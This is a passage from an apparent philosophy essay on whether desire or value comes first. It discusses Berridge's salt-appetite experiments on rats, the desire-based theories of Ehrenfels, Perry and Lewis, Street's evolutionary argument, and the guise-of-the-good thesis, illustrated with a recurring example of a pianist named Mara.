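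The experimenters explain this with a formula which, in simplified notation, gives the pull of a cue as (r + log κ) + γV. Here r is the value that past experience has given the cue, κ represents the present bodily state, and γV is the value of what comes afterwards, reduced because it is further off. In the rats' normal state κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −2, nothing of value comes afterwards, and the lack of salt raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes +3 without any new learning. It matters that the formula adds the effect of the bodily state, because multiplying −2 by any positive number would give another negative number. But the formula doesn't by itself explain why only the salt lever gained. If the rats' brains had added the same amount to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too. The change has to apply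 to saltiness in particular, so the direction of the impulse depends on how the state and the remembered taste combine.

Brain measurements in 21 other rats fit this explanation, although the rats were split among four conditions. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in nerve cells. When rats were short of sodium and saw the salt lever, Fos rose by 1,700 per cent in one part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. A lack of sodium alone raised it less, and in fewer places.

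Other studies seem to show the opposite. In them, newly salt-depleted rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it in their new condition. Robinson and Berridge suggest that these rats chose actions by remembering past results, and the salt had tasted nasty. A cue can bypass this memory. If choosing between actions is the closest rats come to judging what is worth having, then the impulse changed before the judgment did.

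The experiment was small, and the researchers point out that training with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a metal lever as attractive. Still, the effect appeared on the first trial in nearly every rat, and it is hard to see how learning from past pleasure could explain it.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

For many years psychologists thought that hunger was a drive and that food was rewarding because it reduced the drive. Kent Berridge, one of the two experimenters, rejects this view. The philosopher Peter Railton repeats one of Berridge's reasons in his chapter for Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). When researchers kept dogs' stomachs full through a feeding tube, the dogs still had a strong desire to eat when food was in front of them, so they could not have been trying to fill an empty stomach.

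Berridge separates "liking" from "wanting", which normally go together. "Liking" is the pleasure a creature takes in something. Researchers measure it in rats by watching for reactions to taste. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws for sweet tastes, and gape and shake their heads at nasty ones. "Wanting" is the power of a cue to catch a creature's attention and draw it in. It is narrower than ordinary wanting. Mara wants to learn her piano piece even when nothing around her reminds her of it, but seeing the first frame of the next clip triggers "wanting" in Berridge's sense.

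"Wanting" and "liking" can occur separately. Railton mentions drug users who still crave a drug after it stops giving them any euphoria. Conversely, rats that have lost the dopamine system still enjoy tastes. If Mara's tenth clip gives her almost no pleasure but she still can't put the phone down, she may have a mild case of "wanting" without much "liking".

In the salt experiment, over 80 per cent of the rats also showed signs of "liking" in response to the salt lever before any salt arrived. These signs came near the end of the lever's appearance, whereas the rats had approached it almost at once, which might mean that they "wanted" the salt before they "liked" the thought of it. But salt had always followed the lever in training, so they may just have timed their licking to when they expected the taste. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the salt already seemed good to the rats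 when they first approached.

### How experience corrects a desire

The salt appetite changed without any new experience of salt, but people also revise what they want when things turn out differently from what they expected. Railton thinks this kind of revision is part of what desire is. In his account, a person who desires something has some degree of favourable feeling towards the thought of it. The feeling produces both an expectation that the thing will be satisfying or beneficial and motivation to bring it about. If the thing turns out better or worse than expected, the feeling tends to grow stronger or weaker.

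Suppose that Mara wants to play her piece for friends. She expects her enjoyment to be 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her desire to play is equally strong. But she is too nervous to hear the music, and her enjoyment is only 4, so the error is 4 − 8 = −4. If each experience corrects half of the error, her desire to play for friends falls to 6. Another evening at 4 would lower it to 5. Meanwhile, she has been practising alone. She expected this to be a chore, rating it 3, but her enjoyment is 7, so her desire to practise rises to 5. The numbers and the halving are invented, since Railton gives no such rule, but they illustrate how the strength of a desire can move toward the enjoyment its object actually brings. In the salt case, by contrast, a change in the body turned aversion into attraction before there was any outcome to learn from.

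An obvious objection is that Mara has only learned some facts. She always wanted to enjoy herself, and she used to believe that playing for friends was a way to do it. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) makes this objection to an earlier paper by Railton, using the example of someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because she expects a new and pleasant taste. Presumably she really wants the taste, and the fruit is only a means to it.

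Railton considers the same objection to his own case of a young lawyer who longs to become a partner in her firm, succeeds, and finds that she doesn't want that life. He answers with Hume's observation that we can be fully convinced that a distant good is greater and still prefer a nearer one. If correcting a belief were enough to correct a desire, this would not happen. So desires must have their own learning process, which can fail in its own way. This seems right about Mara at midnight, who already believes that the clips are not worth watching. It is less convincing about the fruit. As Hume also said, someone who learns that a fruit is bitter may stop wanting it at once, and then tasting it has no desire left to correct.

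Railton doesn't claim that hunger works this way. Hunger, as people usually conceive of it, is a bodily state that need not represent anything. A man who is hungrier than his need for food warrants has not made a mistake. But his desire to eat a particular meal includes a favourable picture of eating it, and the meal may disappoint him. A desire can thus develop from an impulse. Dewey takes this idea much further in his account of how ends grow out of impulses.

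The salt rats raise a difficulty for Hume's account of where desires come from, which Railton adopts as a starting point. On this account, a person takes pleasure in something, keeps an idea of that pleasure, and desires the thing when the idea returns. The rats had no pleasant idea of strong salt. Railton's definition still holds, because it requires only that the creature now regard the thing favourably, and creatures may come to do so without remembering a pleasure.

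### A grasp of the good or a bodily regulator?

Salt was good for the rats that had lost sodium. A value-first philosopher can say that their attraction to the lever was a first, crude grasp of this, and that it was correct before any pleasure could confirm it. Drawing on Scheler, Hammond (2019) argues in *Feeling values* that some of people's emotional experiences are perceptions of value, and that they can justify moral beliefs as seeing justifies beliefs about what is in front of us. Extending this view to rats would be a further step, since a rat that approaches a lever may not be aware of anything as good.

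A desire-first philosopher can describe the same rats without mentioning goodness. Their bodies signalled a salt shortage, the signals changed the effect of a remembered taste, and the rats approached the lever. Animals with such a mechanism would have survived shortages more often than animals without it, which explains why the attraction usually leads to something useful. On this reading, evolution has produced a mechanism for correcting shortages, and calling salt "good" only means that the rats now want or need it.

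Wanting something is different from needing it, however. A rat too ill to want salt might still need it badly, and it seems natural to say that salt would be good for the rat. The desire-first philosopher can reply that the rat would want salt if it were well, but must then explain why that imagined desire matters more than the rat's present indifference.

Sending the signals to an animal that already had plenty of sodium would not settle the matter. If the animal then sought out salt, the signals would be guiding it and not the goodness of salt, but a value-first philosopher could accept this. Stimulating the brain in the right way can make people see things that are not there, and nobody concludes that normal vision fails to detect real objects. The craving of drug users who no longer enjoy the drug is strong evidence that an impulse can be powerful when its object gives no pleasure. This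 counts against the view that every impulse reveals a value, but it doesn't refute the view that impulses reveal value only when they are working properly.

*Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on the philosophy of mind, takes a position between the two readings. It treats pleasure and displeasure as representations that can be correct or incorrect, because they carry information about what is adaptive. The creature only feels more or less pleasure and doesn't think about what is adaptive. The regulator can therefore be right or wrong, but what is adaptive for an animal is not always good for it. Schneider observed that wild ducks steal eggs from each other to sit on them. The impulse to sit is adaptive on the whole, but a duck is not better off for sitting on another duck's eggs.

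The evidence does rule out some versions of each view. Some desire-first philosophers have thought that things attract us only because they, or things like them, have pleased us before. They would have to explain why the rats approached the lever on the first trial. But the view that things are good because we want them doesn't depend on that claim. The rats needed a memory of saltiness first, so they give no support to value-first philosophers who follow Scheler in holding that we feel an object's value before we represent the object at all. But the view that we want things because they are good doesn't depend on Scheler's order either. Showing that evolution produced the salt appetite wouldn't settle whether value or desire comes first, since evolution also produced eyes, and the objects we see don't depend on our seeing them. Whether values differ from visible objects in a way that makes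 an evolutionary explanation more damaging is a question about what value is, which experiments on rats can't settle.

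## Can being valuable be explained as being desired?

Rats short of sodium want salt, and salt is good for them. A desire-first philosopher would say that the salt is good because the rats want it. But the philosopher must also say whose desires count and under what conditions, and explain what follows when people want worthless or vicious things. The Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels and the American philosophers Ralph Barton Perry and David Lewis each developed a different version of the desire-first view.

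### Wanting what one already has

We ordinarily speak of value as a property of things, like weight. Ehrenfels, writing in the 1890s, could find no such property and thought that believing in one meant believing in something mystical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Christian von Ehrenfels* (2015) points out that he faced much the same choice as Euthyphro. He decided that we ascribe value to things because we desire them.

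On its own, this is a claim about how people come to call things valuable. But Ehrenfels also held that a thing's value is its desirability, by which he meant that someone desires it or would desire it, not that it deserves to be desired. Smith, in *The Theory of Value of Christian von Ehrenfels*, explains that Ehrenfels saw value as a relation between a person and an object, which need not still exist. The Norman victory of 1066 can have value for a French person today, which would be impossible if its value were a property that ended with the battle.

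People also value things they already have. Ehrenfels thought that desires are always for something to exist or happen, or for the person to have it. Mara owns a piano and knows it is hers, so she can't want to acquire it. If value required an actual desire, the piano would have lost its value on the day it arrived. Ehrenfels therefore said that a thing also has value for a person if she would desire it were she not convinced that it existed. Mara would want the piano back if she came home and found it gone, so by this condition it has value for her while she still has it. The condition works less well for another of Smith's examples, being alive. A person who was not convinced that she was alive would be in a very strange state, and her desires in that state might be a poor guide to what she values now.

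To measure a thing's value, Ehrenfels compared two pictures. The person imagines as vividly and completely as possible that the thing exists, and then that it doesn't. The thing has value for her if imagining that it exists leaves her higher on the scale from displeasure to pleasure, and the wider the gap, the greater the value. Suppose Mara is at +2 when she imagines her living room with the piano and at −5 when she imagines it without. The gap is 7. A man fighting an illness that keeps getting worse may be at −6, but he still has something to fight for if giving up would put him at −8. (The numbers are invented.)

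Ehrenfels denied that people always want their own pleasure, although his account sounds like hedonism. Someone can want her remote descendants to acquire a taste for oysters, or wish that the Spanish Inquisition had never happened, although she will never experience the result. The thought of the outcome makes her happier than the thought of its absence, but her happiness is not what she wants. Delamare (2026), in *Christian von Ehrenfels on Desire as "Promotion of Happiness"*, concludes that comparing the two thoughts is best understood as a way to find out what we desire. If so, the gap of 7 is evidence of how much Mara would want the piano, and the piano gets its value from her wanting it.

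### The value of one more loaf

Ehrenfels thought that ethics had hardly advanced since the Greeks, and he looked to the Austrian economists, above all Carl Menger, for something more rigorous. He borrowed their law of marginal utility, according to which each additional unit of a good tends to be worth less than the one before.

The economics site Mises Wire illustrates the law with a man called John, who has four loaves of bread and ranks the ends he could use them for. His third end is to get a shirt, and his fourth is to feed wild birds. If he lost a loaf, he would give up feeding the birds, so each of the four loaves is worth only as much to him as feeding the birds. If he had three loaves and lost one, he would give up the shirt, so each loaf would be worth more to him. The value of a loaf changes with how many of John's wants the bread can meet, even though the bread itself stays the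 same.

A value-first philosopher can accept all this about bread, which is only a means to other things. But Ehrenfels applied the law to people's characters too. He thought we value a disposition highly only when more of it would promote the general good. One more kind neighbour makes a great difference in a town where nobody visits the sick, but may be a nuisance where the sick already have too many visitors. He objected to utilitarians who inferred a disposition's high ethical value from its general usefulness.

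But this argument has a gap, because the law is about the value of one more unit, and people who praise honesty are usually not talking about that. The fourth loaf is worth little to John, although losing all four would be a disaster. Similarly, one more honest person may add little to an honest town, but it does not follow that honesty has little value there.

### Desire or feeling?

If marginal utility applies to Mara's clips, the first of the evening is a treat and the fortieth is worth hardly anything. But at midnight she may want the fortieth clip as much as she wanted the first. Ehrenfels held that a thing's value is proportional both to the strength of the desire and to the gap in feeling, because he expected the two to rise and fall together. Berridge's work on "wanting" and "liking" suggests that they don't always. Ehrenfels would then have to decide whether the fortieth clip's value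 depends on Mara's strong desire or her faint enjoyment.

His teacher Alexius Meinong would have chosen the enjoyment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Meinong was the first of the two to insist that feeling and desire are different, and that he thought feelings determine value. These feelings depend on a judgment. Someone who values a thing is glad to judge that it exists, or sorry to judge that it doesn't. Mara can be glad of the piano she already owns, so Meinong can explain its value without imagining it gone. He can also say that the fortieth clip has almost no value for her, however much she wants it.

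But gladness often seems to depend on an earlier desire, as it does for the supporter whose team has won. Smith notes that, for Ehrenfels, desire must sometimes come before the feelings that go with it. Each side therefore has a case that the other finds hard to explain.

### Perry: any interest will do

In *The Definition of Value* (1914), Perry tried to avoid choosing between liking and wanting. He argued that to like something one has is to try to prolong it, so even enjoyment involves some striving, and that to want something one lacks is to look forward to having it. He used "interest" broadly enough to cover both, and held that a thing has value to the extent that it fulfils an interest. "To like or dislike an object," he wrote, "is to create that object's value." On his view any interest counts, no matter who has it or how foolish it is.

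On Perry's definition, the interest can be anybody's, not just the speaker's. Moore had argued that if "good" meant only "I like this", two people arguing about whether a painting is good would be talking about different things, each about their own liking. Perry agreed, but on his definition they can both be talking about whether the painting fulfils interests, and either can be wrong.

Perry supported the definition by comparing values with colours. People speak of a dull day or a tiresome place as though these qualities belonged to the day or the place. Perry thought that when people attend to them closely, they find that the qualities are a matter of their own response. In contrast, no amount of attention makes the blue of the sky seem to belong to the person looking at it. This is persuasive about dullness but less so about the wrongness of a beating, which most people would still place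 in the beating however long they thought about it.

If all interests create value, Mara's clips and her piece are both valuable. Perry still wanted to say that some things are better than others, and thought he could do so without appealing to any further good. He argued that if we ranked fulfilled interests by some other standard, such as nobility, then nobility would be what value really was, and fulfilling an interest would not be enough to create value. So he can rank outcomes only by quantity, with one better than another if it fulfils more interest.

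Perry then went through the standards other philosophers had proposed and tried to show that each reduced to quantity. Some had said that the good is what satisfies a person's whole self rather than a passing impulse. The only reason Perry could find for giving the whole self precedence was that an organised life fulfils more of a person's interests than a disorderly one. He also argued that a community's interest outranks a private one only because it includes more.

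This gives the sensible result that the piano piece is better than Mara's next clip. The clip fulfils a short-lived interest but frustrates her interest in being awake tomorrow, while the piece fulfils an interest she has had for months, as well as her sister's interest in hearing it. The result doesn't depend on classing piano music as a higher pleasure.

Adding interests together is harder than Perry makes it look. Ehrenfels had imagined two people who are exactly alike except that one's feelings are 50% stronger. They would make the same choices in every situation, so nobody could discover the difference, and he concluded that they value things equally. He thought that only the direction and relative strength of a person's decisions matter. But relative strength only compares one person's wants with each other. To weigh Mara's interest in sleep against her sister's interest in music, Perry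 needs a unit that applies to both of them. He doesn't need one when one outcome fulfils every interest that the other does and more, but real choices are seldom like that.

False beliefs raise another problem. A man who likes a quack remedy because he thinks it will cure him has an interest in it. Ehrenfels granted that the remedy has value for the man, though he called this an error of valuation. Perry left open whether an interest that rests on a false belief creates value. He saw that if it did not, he would have to give up the claim that any interest is enough to create value.

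### Lewis: wanting to want

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, Lewis (1999) defined a value as something that "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, sets out what Lewis meant by valuing, ideal conditions and "we". For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which means vividly and thoroughly imagining what it would be like. "We" may include many people or few, depending on how widely they share the disposition, and in the extreme case it refers only to the speaker.

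Mara wants the next clip, but she doesn't want to want it and would be relieved to lose the desire. So she doesn't value the clip in Lewis's sense. She does want to want to practise, even on evenings when she doesn't want to practise. Lewis can therefore agree with her description of herself at midnight, but Perry can't, because he has to say that her liking for the clips gives them value.

Lewis also allows that she could be wrong about whether learning the piano piece is a value for her. It is one if she still wants to want it after properly imagining what it involves, including the months of scales, her sore wrists and the same eight bars every night. If she no longer does, learning the piece was not a value for her, though she had sincerely valued it.

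However, acquaintance may not always improve a person's desires. Someone who imagines an operation in full detail, including the incision and the smell, may recoil from it even if she badly needs it. Lewis can reply that she would still want to want it, and that she should imagine the years of health just as vividly. That seems right for most patients, but it assumes that a person can imagine both equally vividly, and someone with a horror of blood may be unable to do that.

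Lewis thought it an advantage of his theory that it links value to motivation. If learning the piece is a value for Mara, then in the right conditions she would at least want to want it. Nolan finds a limit to this link. Many people think they should sometimes keep a promise even when breaking it would bring about more good, and Lewis rejected the view that ethics is only about producing good results. His theory explains why a person might pursue what is good, but not what would move her to keep a promise in such a case. One solution is that she values keeping her own promises, which Nolan thinks is close to what Lewis believed.

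### Is what we want good?

Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the best-known objection to definitions of goodness. If "good" meant "what we desire", then asking whether what we desire is good would be asking whether what we desire is what we desire, and nobody needs to ask that. But people do ask whether what they desire is good, and they aren't confused. Moore also considered the proposal that the good is what we desire to desire, and he rejected it for the same reason, more than eighty years before Lewis defended a version of it.

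Perry replied that this kind of argument would prove too much, because no definition perfectly matches what speakers have in mind. A circle is a figure whose points are all equally far from its centre, even though most people have to think before they accept this. A desire-first philosopher can also reply that her theory is a discovery about value, not a definition of a word. People could wonder what water was for centuries before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. Lewis can't give this second reply, since he meant his theory to be true by definition. He has to say that the definition is correct but far from obvious. Either reply is enough to show that Moore's argument is not a proof.

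Moore also objected that if a thing gets its value from somebody's interest in it, nothing can be good in itself. Perry answered that the whole made up of the object and the interest has value in itself, much as a pair of lines has parallelism though each line is parallel only to the other. This answer is consistent, but it implies that Mara's liking the piece is good in itself and the piece is not. A music lover may object that the piece itself has that value.

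Moore's question also raises a problem that a better theory of definition doesn't solve. To learn that a thing is good is to learn of a reason to pursue it, and a fact about somebody's psychology does not seem to supply one. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, describes how desire-first philosophers turn this point to their advantage. If an act's being worth doing were just its leading to knowledge, a person could recognize that an act was worth doing and not be moved at all. Desires do move people, so they are a more promising way to explain why goodness seems to motivate us.

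But the link to motivation is strongest in the least plausible version of the view, which says that a thing is good for Mara if she wants it now. Perry's definition includes the interests of strangers, which may not motivate her at all. Lewis's definition depends on what she would want to want after a difficult act of imagination, which may motivate her only weakly.

Finlay, in *Responding to Normativity*, accepts that reasons depend on desire but thinks the usual argument for this view, from motivation, fails. The argument assumes that people are always motivated when they judge that they have a reason to act, but some people's moral judgments don't motivate them. If such judgments motivate only sometimes, the motivation could come from a separate desire to do what one has reason to do, so the reason itself need not depend on a desire. Defining desire as whatever motivates doesn't fix the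 argument. A woman who hears of suffering textile workers and is moved to help then has a desire by definition, but she may have it because she sees a reason to help.

### Counting blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Ehrenfels and Perry have to say that counting grass is valuable, and so does Lewis if the man would still want to want it after imagining the alternatives.

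Rawls accepted a similar conclusion. He said that we would first look for another explanation, such as that the man fears other people and counts grass to avoid them. But if there is none, and nothing can change him, Rawls thought that counting grass really is his good. This reply is more convincing if we remember that it is about what is good *for him*. A friend who cared about the man would not drag him to concerts he hated. It doesn't follow that counting grass is worthwhile, and a desire-first philosopher who wants to explain that kind of value still has to explain why counting grass seems so pointless.

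Heathwood calls a more general form of this worry perhaps the strongest argument against desire-based reasons. If we ask the man why he counts, he may say he wants to know the total. If we keep asking why, sooner or later he will reach something he just wants. If he has no reason for that desire, it is arbitrary, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary state could justify anything.

The obvious reply is that value-first explanations also come to an end, since someone who says that knowledge is good in itself can't give a further reason either. But that explanation ends in a supposed truth about what is worth having, whereas the grass counter's ends in a fact about himself. A better reply is that reflection can constrain desires even if nothing outside them does. *The Primacy of the Passions* holds that value consists in the order that reflection and deliberation impose on desire. A whim that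 clashes with everything else a person cares about would then create little or no value. But the grass counter's desires may be well ordered too, so this view could still count his grass counting as valuable.

Cruel desires are harder to accept as sources of value than pointless ones. On Perry's definition, a bully's enjoyment has some value, though his victim's suffering normally outweighs it. But if ten thousand spectators each gain 1 unit from watching a man suffer, and the man loses 1,000, the spectacle has a net value of 9,000. Perry could reply that this count leaves out further harms, because people who enjoy such shows become dangerous to one another and frustrate many other interests. That may be true, but most people would condemn the show without knowing whether it had these effects.

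Lewis can say that few people who fully imagined the victim's pain would want to want it. A sadist might, since he enjoys imagining the pain. Lewis could answer that "we" are not sadists, so we speak truly when we call cruelty worthless. He denied that his theory implies that different things would have been values if we had all been sadists, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

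### Why should only informed desires count?

Ehrenfels required the most vivid and complete picture of a thing, and Lewis required full imaginative acquaintance. Both were idealising, which means counting the desires people would have in better conditions, not just the ones they have. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what entitles a desire-first philosopher to do this.

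A desire-first view can't justify preferring the desires of calm and well-informed people on the grounds that they are better at detecting value, because on that view there is no value to detect until people have desires. That justification would make sense if value were independent of desire, as temperature is independent of the thermometer that measures it. Enoch suspected that philosophers idealise desires because actual ones give embarrassing results, and he thought this was not a good enough reason.

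David Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives a good answer by arguing that people need information to understand what it is they want. If Mara believes the piece takes a week to learn, her desire is for something easier than the real piece. Correcting her makes her desire about the real piece, rather than bringing her closer to an independent fact about its value. Similarly, votes determine who wins an election, but voters still need the right names on the ballot to choose the candidate they want.

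This defends Lewis better than it defends philosophers who idealise more heavily. A philosopher who counts only calm desires needs some other justification, as officials would if they counted only the votes of calm people, because calmness doesn't change which piece Mara is thinking about. The philosopher could point out that people often trust their calm desires more. But this would leave out someone who thinks he sees most clearly when he is angry, and it is not obvious that a desire-first philosopher can explain why he should be left out.

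### Would it be a coincidence?

If value does not depend on desire, it is puzzling that people so often want what is good. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argued against realists, who hold that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes. She argued that natural selection has deeply influenced what human beings value. Parents who cared about their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and most people now think it obvious that parents should care for their children.

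Street asked realists how selection was related to these independent truths. If there was no relation, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our attitudes to match them. She compared relying on such a coincidence to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there was a relation, the realist might say that our ancestors survived because they could detect what was good. But biologists don't need that hypothesis. Caring about children made people look after them, which helped the children survive whether or not looking after them was good.

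A desire-first philosopher doesn't have to explain a coincidence between people's attitudes and what is valuable, since on this view value depends on those attitudes. But if value depends on what people would ideally desire, this advantage shrinks the more their ideal desires would differ from their actual ones, because there is less reason to expect that what they now want is good.

Enoch, a realist, gave the best-known reply in a later paper. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led our ancestors to value what helped them survive, so they were roughly right about what was good, even though goodness played no part in producing their attitudes. This would explain the correlation between their attitudes and what was good, just as two clocks can show the same time because the same person set them both.

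Street objects that the realist has no right to assume that survival is good, since selection would have given us that opinion whether or not it was true. The realist can answer that nobody can check the senses without using them, so we must be allowed to rely on our own faculties to some extent. The comparison is imperfect, because a full account of how someone sees a tree includes the tree, while Enoch's account of why people value survival would be the same if survival were worthless. Enoch has explained why our attitudes would be roughly correct if survival is good, but it is still luck that selection favoured something good.

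The argument also supports the desire-first view less than it weakens realism. Street argues against the view that value is independent of all our attitudes, which include considered judgments about what is worth doing as well as desires. Someone could accept everything she says about evolution and still hold that value depends on attitudes that are not simply desires.

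## Do we desire things because they seem good?

Street's argument leaves open that value might depend on some attitude other than desire. That attitude might be a thing's seeming good to someone, provided that this differs from wanting it. Many philosophers think it does. They accept the guise of the good, usually as the view that we want things because they seem good to us in some respect. If they are right, Aristotle rather than Spinoza was right about which comes first in our psychology.

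### What the thesis says

In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum traces versions of the thesis back to Plato and notes that Kant called it an "old formula of the schools".

"Good" is a placeholder in the formula, and Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* (2015) lists the beneficial, the agreeable, the beautiful, the morally right and the lesser evil as things it can stand for. So a man who wants to sleep until noon need not think that sleeping late is virtuous. Nor does the thesis imply that everyone ultimately wants the same thing, which hedonists say is pleasure. The thesis is about how a thing seems to the person who wants it. Someone who drinks medicine because she thinks it is juice isn't pursuing the good it will do her, and someone may want a thing that seems good to him but isn't.

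Philosophers who accept the thesis disagree about what it is for something to seem good.

- Joseph Raz says that it is a belief. He applies the thesis to intentions, and holds that anyone who acts intentionally believes there is some good in the action, though the belief need not be in her mind at the time.
- Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie say that it is an appearance, which may persist when the person believes the thing is worthless.
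- Tenenbaum says that it belongs to the form of wanting. To believe that it is raining is to take it to be true that it is raining, without having a further thought about truth. In the same way, he thinks, to want to swim is to take swimming to be good, without having a further thought about goodness.

Daniel Friedrich, a contributor to Lauria and Deonna's book on desire, holds a view close to Tenenbaum's. A person can assert that the door is shut or order that it be shut, and the two utterances differ in force. Friedrich thinks that desire has its own force, which consists in a feeling of need, the sense that one must have the thing.

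### Mud, green books and radios

The main argument for the thesis is that we can't make sense of people who see nothing good in what they want. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that when people act intentionally, we can ask them for their reasons. Tenenbaum illustrates this with someone pumping water. If she says she wants the water to go a mile further south, we still want to know what for, but if she says it will reach children who have no clean water, we stop asking. Anscombe called an answer like the second one a desirability characterisation.

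In Anscombe's best-known example, a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. Anscombe thought that a listener would try to find out what he saw in it. If he replied that anything can be an object of desire and he happens to want this, he would be talking "fair nonsense". She meant the example to prove that "I just want it" does not always describe a possible desire. Her point doesn't depend on mud being worthless, because the man would make sense if he said that he loved the smell.

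In his encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum makes the technical objection that a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so strictly nobody can desire one, just as nobody can believe one. We can easily fix the example by making the man want to *own* a saucer of mud. Anscombe's other example avoids the problem because it is about an action. A man hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof, and says he did it for no particular reason. We often accept that answer from people who have been doodling, but we don't accept it from him, because, Anscombe argues, an action this elaborate must have a point in the agent's own eyes.

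The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1993) described a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He doesn't want the music or anything else that having a radio on might bring. The man has the kind of disposition to act that Michael Smith identifies with desire, but it seems to give him no reason to turn on a radio. Quinn went further than Anscombe and concluded that when a desire does make an action reasonable, it is because the person sees something good in the action. This challenges desire-first philosophers as well as Smith, because if a bare urge gives nobody a reason to do anything, it is hard to see how it could make its object good.

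Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, writing in the same book as Friedrich, reply that the man would be more puzzling if he did think it good to turn on radios, since we would then have to understand the opinion as well as the behaviour. They think he lacks the wider pattern that normally goes with a desire, such as a tendency to make long-term plans around it. Lauria and Deonna doubt that a policy of turning on radios would make him any less strange. They also suggest that a woman who did see good in turning radios on would be irrational to leave them off.

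It probably would, but this only shows that her action makes sense given her outlook, and Anscombe wanted the outlook to make sense too. That requires the person to see some particular good in the thing that a listener can recognise, not just to find it good. Defenders of the thesis generally put no limit on what a person may see as good, so this argument supports a narrower claim than theirs. Orsi's survey raises a related difficulty. If a man can see his enemy's destruction as good, why can't he see the mere satisfaction of his own wants as good? The man with the mud could then answer that having it is good because it satisfies his want.

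### An appearance that outlasts belief

Gary Watson described a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his racket into his opponent's face. The player need not believe, even for a moment, that doing so would be good in any way. If the guise of the good required people to believe that what they desire is good, he would be a clear counterexample.

Stampe and Oddie can compare the player to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. One line looks longer, and still does after the viewer has measured both. In the same way, hitting the opponent looks good to the player although he knows it isn't. This also answers the question Mara raised for Aristotle, of how the next clip can seem good to her when she would deny that it is worth watching. The clip looks good to her, but she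 doesn't believe the appearance. Tenenbaum cites Jessica Moss, who reads Aristotle this way.

Oddie also supports the view by arguing that judgments of value must start from some kind of experience, as judgments of colour start from seeing, and that this experience can't itself be a belief about value. Desires could be this experience. Mara's desire to learn the piece would then be her evidence that it is worth learning, and like other evidence it could mislead her.

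The comparison with illusions is less helpful when people act. Hardly anyone who has just measured the lines goes on to treat one as longer, but people often do what they think is a mistake. Tenenbaum's example is a student who watches a whole season of a series instead of studying, while believing that studying is better. On Davidson's account, she judges that studying is best given everything relevant, but also judges, without qualification, that watching is best. The two judgments don't contradict each other, because the first is conditional on her evidence, though it is irrational to hold both. Critics reply that weak-willed people often act against their unqualified judgment too. Tenenbaum thinks the student need not judge watching to be *best*. She treats it as good because of an appearance she has already discounted, much as people sometimes believe things on evidence they know to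 be poor. This describes her fairly, but it doesn't explain why appearances of value are so much harder to resist than the illusion that one line is longer. Nobody feels that a line must be longer, so Friedrich's feeling of need might explain the difference.

A thing can also appear good to someone who does not desire it. Döring and Eker point out that a person may think it would have been good if Mozart had lived longer, but she can only wish for this, not desire it. Federico Lauria imagines a clinically depressed Othello, to whom Desdemona's well-being still appears good, though he can't bring himself to want it. Michael Stocker used depression similarly in *Desiring the Bad* (1979). These examples count against Oddie's view that desiring something and its appearing good are the same state, but not against the weaker claim that a thing must appear good to anyone who desires it.

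Friedrich also doubts that a desire can be incorrect in the way an illusion is. He thinks someone who wants flowers on her grave has not made a mistake, even if the flowers will do nobody any good. A follower of Oddie would have to say either that she has made a mistake or that the flowers are worth something after all. Most people who have put flowers on a grave would probably say they are worth something.

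### Attention and feeling

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explained much of desire in terms of attention. Someone desires a thing in this sense when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. He imagined eagerly reading computer advertisements and seeing every new feature as a reason to buy a new computer, while judging that he has no good reason to. Orsi's survey quotes Scanlon as saying that desire involves "a tendency to see something as a reason", but also that it involves more than this. His view is close to the guise of the good, though he speaks of reasons where others speak of goodness.

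Scanlon's account describes Mara's evening well. Each clip ends with a glimpse of another, which keeps drawing her attention to apparent reasons to watch one more. But the account doesn't settle whether those apparent reasons explain her desire or her desire explains them. A hungry woman notices every bakery on the street, and the natural explanation is that she is hungry. Spinoza could accept everything Scanlon says about attention and still hold that appetite comes first.

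Mark Johnston appealed to feeling instead of attention. In *The Authority of Affect* (2001), he argued that feelings such as delight and disgust can reveal how appealing or repellent things are. Someone unmoved by music might learn from her friends that a melody is lovely, but she wouldn't know what was lovely about it. If she then wanted to hear the melody, her desire wouldn't make sense to her in the way it does to people who feel the melody's appeal. Johnston's view is close to Scheler's, but it doesn't depend on Scheler's claim that people feel a thing's value before they can picture the thing.

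Johnston's view would suit a value-first philosopher, because on that view people have something like direct contact with value. But the smell of frying onions is delightful before lunch and cloying after it, though the onions haven't changed. A follower of Johnston can say that being full hides the appeal of the smell, as darkness hides a colour. A desire-first philosopher will say that hunger produced the appeal. Both explanations fit the experience, so we can't use it to choose between them.

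### Bramble's argument that evaluation comes first

Bramble, in *Evaluative Beliefs First*, defends an unusually strong form of the psychological claim. He thinks the only thing each of us wants for its own sake is that things go better rather than worse. Every other desire combines this one with a belief that some particular thing would be good. On this view, Mara wants to play the piano because she wants the world to go better and believes that her playing would make it a little better.

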